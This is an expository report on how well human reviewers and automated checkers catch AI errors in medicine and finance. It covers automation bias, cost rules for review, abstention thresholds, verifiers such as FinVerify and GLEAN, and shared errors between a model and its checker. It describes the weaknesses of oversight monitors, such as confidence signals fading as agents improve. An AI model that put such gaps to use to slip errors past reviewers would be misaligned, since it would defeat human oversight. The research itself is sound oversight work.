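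Errors of omission are harder to guard against. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis has a specific claim to test, but a radiologist who doubts an unmarked image has to search all of it, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking helped explain the drop. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

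### Why a better system may make a worse checker

The pessimistic argument about human checking is that people get worse at it as the system improves. As errors become rare, reviewers come to expect the system to be right. They then check less carefully, and over the years they lose the skill to notice mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made an early version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge wrote that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor it. But even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the ability to do it well. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest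 investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Experiments on visual search support the claim about rarity. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

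Although the second group missed a larger share of the tools, it would miss fewer in total. In 10,000 images, the first group would miss 350 of 5,000 tools, and the second would miss 30 of 100. Similarly, as an agent's errors become rarer, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them while fewer get through. The check would then contribute less, but patients and customers would be safer than before.

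Reviewers also have a good reason to expect agreement. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor working alone is also wrong in 10%, with the mistakes independent. When one of them is right and the other wrong, each is equally likely to be the one who is right. If the agent's error rate then falls to 1%, the position changes:

- The agent is wrong and the doctor right in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of cases.
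- The agent is right and the doctor wrong in 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.9% of cases.

The doctor is now wrong in about 92% of these disagreements. A doctor with no further evidence is therefore right to defer, even though this lets through nearly every error the agent makes. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would mostly make them reject correct answers. To do better, they need evidence that helps them tell the agent's rare errors from their own more common ones.

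People can pay so much less attention when using a better system that their decisions get worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 recruiters to assess job applications with the help of algorithms of differing quality. Recruiters with the more accurate algorithm spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the weaker one. This is direct evidence for the pessimistic argument, though it comes from recruitment, where a mistake is less alarming than in a hospital.

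The evidence on fading skill is thinner. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study covered only the 1,443 examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. They may have grown used to the AI's prompts, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

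Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, add that automating routine cases leaves doctors with the hardest ones and takes away the practice they got from the rest. They did not test this experimentally, but part of their argument fits the comparison of the agent MIRA with physicians, who did much worse than usual on the cases MIRA got wrong. Even an attentive reviewer whose skills have not declined may therefore miss the remaining errors because those cases are difficult.

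### How often doctors follow wrong advice

CORA is a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it relied on. In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues published a test of it with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their choice. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

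Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. With CORA's help they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
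| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. When CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

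That contrast is based on only 48 decisions, and the plausible range for the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the sources. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its sources more highly. The study therefore shows that physicians deferred more often when the sources seemed to support the answer, but not that the citations caused them to defer.

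The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how well the physicians checked CORA:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a detection rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, physicians rejected its answer 67 times (10%), mostly by keeping a wrong answer of their own. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who had its help.

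The physicians caught 31 of CORA's errors, and each time they had already chosen the right answer before they saw CORA's. In another 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and no physician found the right answer by examining CORA's answer and its sources.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers but which is not one of the strongest models. The version that ran on GPT-5 scored 93.0% on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the test. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to catch, but the study cannot show whether they would catch a larger or smaller share.

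Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

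| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this drop may have nothing to do with the suggestions. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not have radiologists read the images without AI, so it is unknown how often they would have misjudged the same 12 images on their own. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. But the high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the problem. If people trust a system more when it seldom fails, radiologists might follow wrong suggestions more readily when they are rare.

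The missing comparison, with doctors who did not see the AI's suggestion, matters because doctors and AI often make the same mistake independently. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI ran in the background every time, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some consultations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the matching errors would have happened without the AI.

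*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI falsely marked an aneurysm in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected readers fully here but only partially in the mammography experiment, perhaps because an expert can inspect a marked blood vessel and see that it is normal, while a BI-RADS rating depends more on judgment.

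### Why one study found a rate of only 7%

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower automation bias rate of about 7% among 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that laboratories need for one kind of DNA test.

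In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a specialist who had been right alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the specialist had been wrong from the start, so the 7% doesn't measure how often specialists followed wrong suggestions. The same calculation for CORA would give 17 of 736, or 2%, even though physicians who were right gave way to its wrong answers in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The 7% is therefore no evidence that pathologists resist wrong advice better than radiologists do.

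With the AI's estimates, the specialists corrected 29 wrong judgments but changed 38 right ones to wrong, even though their estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average. The improved average would mislead a laboratory that cares only about the 25% line. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between a person's first and second attempts.

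The specialists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They gave up a correct judgment 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases their estimates were 28 percentage points from the truth with it and 19 points without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

### Whether a doctor with a model beats the model alone

Checking makes sense if the person and the system together do better than the system alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference sources, but it hardly improved their scores. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

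Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that the physicians had not known how to use the model well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they instructed a version of GPT-4 to follow a fixed procedure. The physician and the model each analyse the case, then the model lists where they agree and disagree and criticises both sets of diagnoses. This time, the model's help clearly raised the scores of the 70 physicians who took part.

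*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a newer model, GPT-5, in kidney medicine. The 97 doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as right if it included the correct one. Doctors in one group could revise their answers after seeing the model's suggestions.

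| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The scores measure different things, so only the figures within a row are comparable. In every row, AI alone did better than doctors with AI, though the difference in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. Reviews of the wider literature are slightly more favourable to teams. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a doctor with a model does not always beat the model alone, which implies that it sometimes does. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which teams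 beat both the person alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers had expected.

Rejecting good advice contributed far more to the shortfall in the kidney trial than accepting bad advice did. Doctors corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 answers that began right became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 probably include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the figure overstates how well doctors resisted wrong advice.

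Radiologists have also been reluctant to rely on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its findings too little weight. Its help was most useful when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, but it made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

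A doctor who cannot tell when advice is right may defer to it too much or too little. Sánchez suggests that a doctor's ability to tell depends on how easy the advice is to check. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot. But checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a doctor who could not have reached it alone will struggle to judge it.

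More time may help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial by Goh's group, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The trial does not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the model's advice.

These results seriously weaken the assumption that adding a doctor must make a capable model safer, but they do not show that hospitals should remove the doctor. All four trials in the table used cases or questions prepared in advance, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient or order another test. Average scores also count all errors equally, so a doctor who introduces several harmless errors while catching one fatal one lowers the average, even though the check may still be worthwhile.

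### Warnings and second signatures at Citigroup

Two accidents at the American bank Citigroup, neither caused by an AI agent, show that people can miss enormous errors. In one of them, in May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the penalty notice that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in 2024, the trader typed the figure into the field for quantity instead of the one for value, which created an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion of it and sent the remaining $189 billion to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

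The software had displayed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. It allowed the trader to dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest, and the trader did so. In this case a machine was checking a person, but people who check machines can fail in the same way, because someone who sees many unimportant warnings learns to dismiss the important one too. A fixed limit that rejected the whole order would have worked without depending on anyone's attention.

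The maker and checker rule did not prevent the second accident, which the Financial Times reported in February 2025. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. An employee was using a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field already contained 15 zeros, and did not delete them. A second employee, whose job was to check the payment, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment went through. The bank reversed the payment, and no money left Citigroup.

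The error also showed in the bank's balances, so the third employee did not have to spot the extra zeros on the payment screen. A clerk or an ordinary program could check an agent's payments in a similar way, by comparing the day's totals with what the bank expected instead of looking at each proposed payment.

Lenders who override a credit model can add information that it lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Some lending staff received a slider to adjust the model's assessment of a customer, and others did not. This discretion improved lending results. A credit manager who deals with a customer directly may know about a lost contract or a late delivery that is missing from the model's data. However, the result covers all adjustments together and does not show what share of the model's mistakes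 the staff caught.

### What makes reviewers better

One common remedy is to have reviewers reach a judgment before they see the system's answer. CORA's physicians did this, and when CORA was wrong they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct first answers. But they caught CORA's errors only when their first answer had been right, so they might have caught fewer without answering first. Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that saw CORA's answer from the start, which would have tested this.

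In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference could easily be chance, because the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. Seeing the model's analysis first led to scores about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. The trial therefore does not support the idea that the physician should always go first.

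This may be partly because the physicians influenced the model. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the physician entered an opinion first, but in only 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants independent opinions from the physician and the model must therefore hide each one's answer from the other.

One way to deal with the rarity of errors is to plant some. Many airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many they find. Laboratory evidence supports this approach. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback.

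A hospital could also plant errors in an agent's prescriptions, as long as the software stopped every planted error before it reached a patient. The hospital could then estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch, which it cannot otherwise know because nobody records the errors they miss. Singapore's guidance recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent, but an override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. If a pharmacist catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 74%. This figure would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, so the hospital should copy them from mistakes the agent has made.

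The evidence for training is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Some received normal suggestions from a language model, and others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately despite the course. Because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

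Dratsch, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America, proposes teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities would help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and some agents in the Princeton study were barely better than chance at this.

Many developers hope that explanations will let reviewers see where a system went wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

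Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12 points higher than those who worked alone and 7 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice do not clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time. They followed the top item on a ranked list of diagnoses 80% of the time.

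The step-by-step format may have helped partly because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly with it, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But that advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Chanda and colleagues propose that a system should indicate whether a source proves its answer or is only about the same subject, and should require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. They did not test either idea, and the first works only if the system can detect when its evidence is weak.

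## When a human check is worth its cost, and which cases need one

A human check pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the reviewer's time plus the losses the reviewer causes by overriding correct decisions. Six quantities settle the balance:

- p, the agent's error rate
- d, the detection rate, or share of errors that the reviewer notices and corrects
- L, the average loss from an uncorrected error
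- c, the cost of reviewing one decision
- f, the false-override rate, or share of correct decisions that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones
- M, the average loss from a false override

### The cost rule

A share p of decisions is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share d of those, so review saves p × d × L per decision on average. It costs c every time. It also costs (1 − p) × f × M, because the reviewer spoils some of the decisions that were right. The check therefore pays when:

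p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Collecting the terms with p on the left gives the error rate above which a check pays:

p > (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

In an invented example, a bank's agent approves payments to suppliers. An uncorrected error costs $50,000 and a review costs $20. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of correct payments, at $1,000 each. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review is worth its cost when the agent's error rate is above 30 / 40,010, about 0.075%, or roughly one error in 1,300 payments. If the reviewer catches only 30%, that threshold rises to 0.2%, or one in 500.

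An agent that errs in 0.1% of payments falls between these two thresholds. Without a check, its errors cost the bank $50 per payment on average. A check costs about $30 per payment. The better reviewer saves $40, so that check is worth its cost. The weaker one saves only $15, so the bank would save money by ending that check. Ending it would not make the agent safer, and the bank's losses from the agent's errors would rise from $35 to $50 per payment. The rule only compares having this check with having none, so it doesn't settle whether the bank should find a better check, cap the size of payments or stop using the agent.

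A very low error rate can also leave a large number of errors. At 0.05%, a million payments contain 500 errors, which cost $25 million. Checking every payment would cost about $30 million and prevent $20 million in losses, so even the better reviewer isn't worth paying at that rate. If the errors were injuries to patients, the same reviewer would prevent 400 of the 500, and under the rule the hospital would stop checking only if it valued an injury at as little as $50,000.

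About a third of that $30 million comes from false overrides. Even if reviewers worked for free, the threshold would be 0.025%, and below it the reviewer would do more harm than good. The physicians who checked CORA, the system that answers questions about skin disease, caught 34% of its errors and rejected 10% of its right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a free check with those rates does more good than harm only when the system is wrong more than about 23% of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time, which is why the physicians were less accurate than the system alone.

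Two complications affect when a company should stop checking. First, checkers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, which raises the threshold error rate below which checking isn't worth its cost, even as the actual error rate falls towards it. Second, a company may not bear the whole loss from an error. If the bank pays only $10,000 of each $50,000 error and its suppliers bear the rest, its threshold is 0.37%, five times what it would be if the bank bore the full loss. The bank would then drop checks that are worth their cost when its suppliers' losses are counted too.

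### Choosing the cases to review

The rule also works for a single decision, with p as the chance that this decision is wrong and L as the loss if it is. This matters because an average can hide large differences. Suppose 20,000 of the bank's million payments go to new suppliers and contain 400 of the 500 errors. With the better reviewer, the bank's choices look like this:

| | Payments reviewed | Errors left | Total cost of errors and checking |
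|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 500 | $25.0 million |
| Check everything | 1,000,000 | 100 | $35.0 million |
| Check new suppliers only | 20,000 | 180 | $9.6 million |

Selective review saves more than $15 million, while checking every case loses money. But selective review leaves 80 more errors, which a hospital might not accept.

Payments are easier to sort by the amount at stake than by the risk of error, because a bank knows a payment's size before it knows whether the payment is wrong. If every payment has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the better reviewer is worth the cost when an error would lose more than about $75,000.

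Sorting cases by risk requires a risk estimate for each one, usually based on the agent's confidence. The agent acts alone when its confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise escalates the case to a person or declines to answer (abstention). Ranking cases requires only good discrimination, but applying the cost rule also requires good calibration, because the rule compares a probability with sums of money.

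### When declining beats answering

Abstention is an extreme check that needs no reviewer. It stops every answer, right or wrong, so d and f are both 100%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, then under the cost rule an agent should decline when its chance of error exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. With a penalty of 9 points, an agent should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right.

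*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents that answer questions from a database of intensive-care records. Such an agent writes a query, looks at the result and tries again if necessary. A clinician who receives a wrong medication count usually can't inspect the query behind it. The researchers added Sentinel, two small programs that use the record of the agent's steps to estimate whether the database can answer the question and whether the agent's answer is right.

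They scored the agents on 2,101 questions, 60 of which the database could not answer. Declining one of those earned a point, and declining any other question earned nothing. These are the average scores for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Sentinel | Declining every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −1.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
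| 9 | −3.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

With the lowest penalty, Sentinel reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raised accuracy on the answered questions from 54% to 69%. With the higher penalties it withheld nearly every answer, so it did no better than a program that always refuses. Always refusing beat all five unaided agents by a wide margin once errors were heavily penalized, but mainly because the agents performed poorly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other four models were smaller and well over a year old. A current model would probably give many more answers worth delivering. The scoring also does not penalize declining a question, although in a hospital somebody would still have to find the answer.

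The study gives reason to doubt that this kind of monitoring will keep working as agents improve. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Sentinel scored 0.92 at telling right answers from wrong ones for the two weakest agents, whose failed attempts were full of visible faults such as rejected queries. It scored 0.76 for GPT-4o, because that model's failures looked more like its successes. The pattern had an exception, as the lowest score, 0.71, was for another weak model. Still, Song and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as agents' failures show fewer visible faults.

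### Errors that the agent makes with confidence

A confidence threshold can't catch an error that the agent makes confidently. One response is to check whether the agent has gathered enough evidence, regardless of its confidence. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tried this in November with Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. When the agent is ready to give a diagnosis, the system hides the diagnosis and the reasoning. It then shows the same model only the history, examination and test results, and has it rate on a five-level scale whether they are enough to support a diagnosis. The half of cases with the highest ratings skip review.

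| Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Many specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging (181) | 79.0% | 84.6% |

In the first group, 85 of the agent's 88 misdiagnoses fell in the half that clinicians would review. Running every consultation five times and accepting the most consistent half gave the same accuracy but took about five times as much computation. Across many specialties, however, the method hardly helped. Using a stronger model as the doctor raised accuracy on the accepted half to 86%, which is still far too low to leave those diagnoses unreviewed.

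As a safeguard, a hospital first tests the method on 120 to 300 of its own cases and sends everything to clinicians if it cannot show that accepted diagnoses are at least 95% accurate. In simulated trials, the cases from many specialties failed this test every time, even when it required only 90% accuracy. But 95% is a modest standard, and proving a much lower error rate takes far more cases. The best result in the table still has an error rate of about 1.1% among accepted cases. If each error cost as much as in the bank's example, that would be nearly 15 times the error rate at which paying a good reviewer becomes worthwhile.

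Asking whether the evidence is sufficient also misses the errors that make up the residual gap, where the agent has the evidence it needs but misreads it. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. The agent had collected the ultrasound findings and got a high sufficiency score, but diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. Four more runs on the same findings gave the right diagnosis, so repetition would have exposed this error. Repetition did not expose some of the liver cancer errors, which stayed the same over five runs when the radiologists' conclusions or the images were missing.

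Whether to send a case to a person should depend on whether the person would improve the result. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy that asks for help as rarely as possible, while keeping missed support below a chosen limit, asks whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold. The value of support is the probability that help would materially improve the output. If all requests are equally burdensome, the agent should make them where help is most likely to improve the output.

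For decisions with a right answer, this value is the chance that the agent is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, or p × d for that case. It can differ greatly from the agent's own uncertainty. A clerk with the same file can add little even when the agent's prediction of whether a borrower will repay is very uncertain, while a clinician could overturn a high-confidence diagnosis with one more test. The theorem does not count the harm from false overrides, so where those are common, the threshold should be higher than it implies.

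A company can learn whether help would have mattered only by asking for it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have their system also send a small random share of the seemingly safe cases for help. If a hospital checks 2% of those cases at random and finds three errors that a clinician can correct, it has probably missed about 147 others. Random checks are slow, but they can reveal errors that the system made with high confidence and that no threshold would select.

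*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead adjusts the threshold continuously. It tracks the failure rate at several confidence levels and releases answers at the most permissive level that the evidence so far supports. A hospital could use it to keep failures close to 5% of released answers, with a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. A failure here means an automatic check found a problem, such as a dose outside the permitted range, so the guarantee does not cover a misdiagnosis that passes the check.

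### Whether a machine can do the checking

Software can check every decision for very little money, so the cost rule favours it even when error rates are low. Its usefulness depends on how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it rejects.

Automated checking works best when a fixed source contains the answer. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for figures that agents take from company accounts. A language model first turns the agent's answer into a structured record of the measure, period, unit and source. Ordinary code then confirms that the quoted numbers appear in the source, compares the answer with figures that the company filed with the American securities regulator, and recalculates totals. The program accepts the answer only if every relevant test passes, rejects it if it can prove a fault, and abstains if the evidence is missing.

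In one test, a model gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. This was the correct sum of four items, so checking the addition would not have caught the error. The company's filing defines the total as five items, and the model had left out $4,804 million of inventory. FinVerify rejected the answer because the true total was $13,750 million.

The researchers compared FinVerify with a language model that simply judged each answer:

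| Answers checked | Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals from company filings | FinVerify | 94 of 96 (98%) | 17 of 501 (3%) |
| | Language model | 92 of 96 (96%) | 247 of 501 (49%) |
| Multi-step financial analyses | FinVerify | 135 of 190 (71%) | 65 of 167 (39%) |
| | Language model | 69 of 190 (36%) | 12 of 167 (7%) |
| Questions about one table and passage | FinVerify | 25 of 93 (27%) | 46 of 483 (10%) |
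| | Language model | 67 of 93 (72%) | 333 of 483 (69%) |

On totals from filings, FinVerify and the language model both caught nearly every error, but the language model also rejected half of the correct answers. The comparison favours FinVerify, which could read the full filings while the language model saw only an excerpt. But access to an authoritative source is what makes such a check strong. When FinVerify had only a table and a passage, it caught about a quarter of the errors.

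Judging by the totals, a program like this could replace most human checking. It accepted 485 of the 600 answers, one of them wrongly, and left 115 for a person. If the bank used it with the same rates, at ten cents per payment, and sent rejections to the better reviewer, it would pay for itself at any error rate above about 0.003%, while human review of every payment is worth its cost only above 0.075%.

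The program would save much less labour on the multi-step analyses, which are closer to an analyst's real work. It accepted only 90 of 357 answers, and 21 of those 90 were wrong. These results may still overstate how well the program works, because Guan and colleagues designed the tests after studying the same 190 errors. By their count, 145 of those errors came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two came from arithmetic or accounting mistakes. A checker that only repeats an agent's arithmetic would therefore miss nearly all of them.

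Medicine has fewer fixed answers to check against, but it has written guidelines. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes GLEAN, a checker that finds the guidelines for the agent's diagnosis and has a language model rate how well each of the agent's steps agrees with them. GLEAN combines the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right, calibrated on 100 cases with known answers. If the result is uncertain, it consults more guidelines and tests whether a rival diagnosis fits the steps equally well.

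The researchers tested GLEAN on diagnoses of three abdominal diseases, half of them wrong. When GLEAN used the larger of two models, 10.8% of the diagnoses in the more confident half were wrong. The researchers do not report detection or false-alarm rates, but the even split between right and wrong diagnoses implies that rejecting the less confident half would catch about 89% of the wrong ones and reject about 11% of the right ones. This is worse than FinVerify's record on filed totals and better than its record on multi-step analyses, though the tests are too different for a strict ranking.

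Much of this ability came from guidelines. A simpler version of GLEAN using the smaller model scored 0.86 at separating right from wrong diagnoses with detailed guidelines and 0.63 without any. But a guideline describes typical patients, and a diagnosis can fit it well and still be wrong. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases with GLEAN's scores found the scores useful, but the study did not measure whether the scores helped them catch more errors.

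GLEAN's rates would make it a good filter for a mediocre agent. If the agent got 50 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, GLEAN would send about 150 cases to clinicians, including 45 of the errors. If the agent got only one wrong, GLEAN would still send about 110 cases to find that error, and clinicians would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

### Two models that make the same mistake

A second language model is the easiest checker to add when there is no fixed source or guideline to check against. It can question the first model as well as judge its answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 challenge Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science questions and kept only the answers that survived without revision. These made up 77% of all answers, and 84.2% of them were right, about 30 percentage points higher than the rate for the rest. On a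 harder test, some weaker pairs did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the questions were too hard for the challenger as well.

Such a check is much weaker if the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

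share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If an agent accepts 5% of false claims and its checker accepts 10%, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Agent's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | None |

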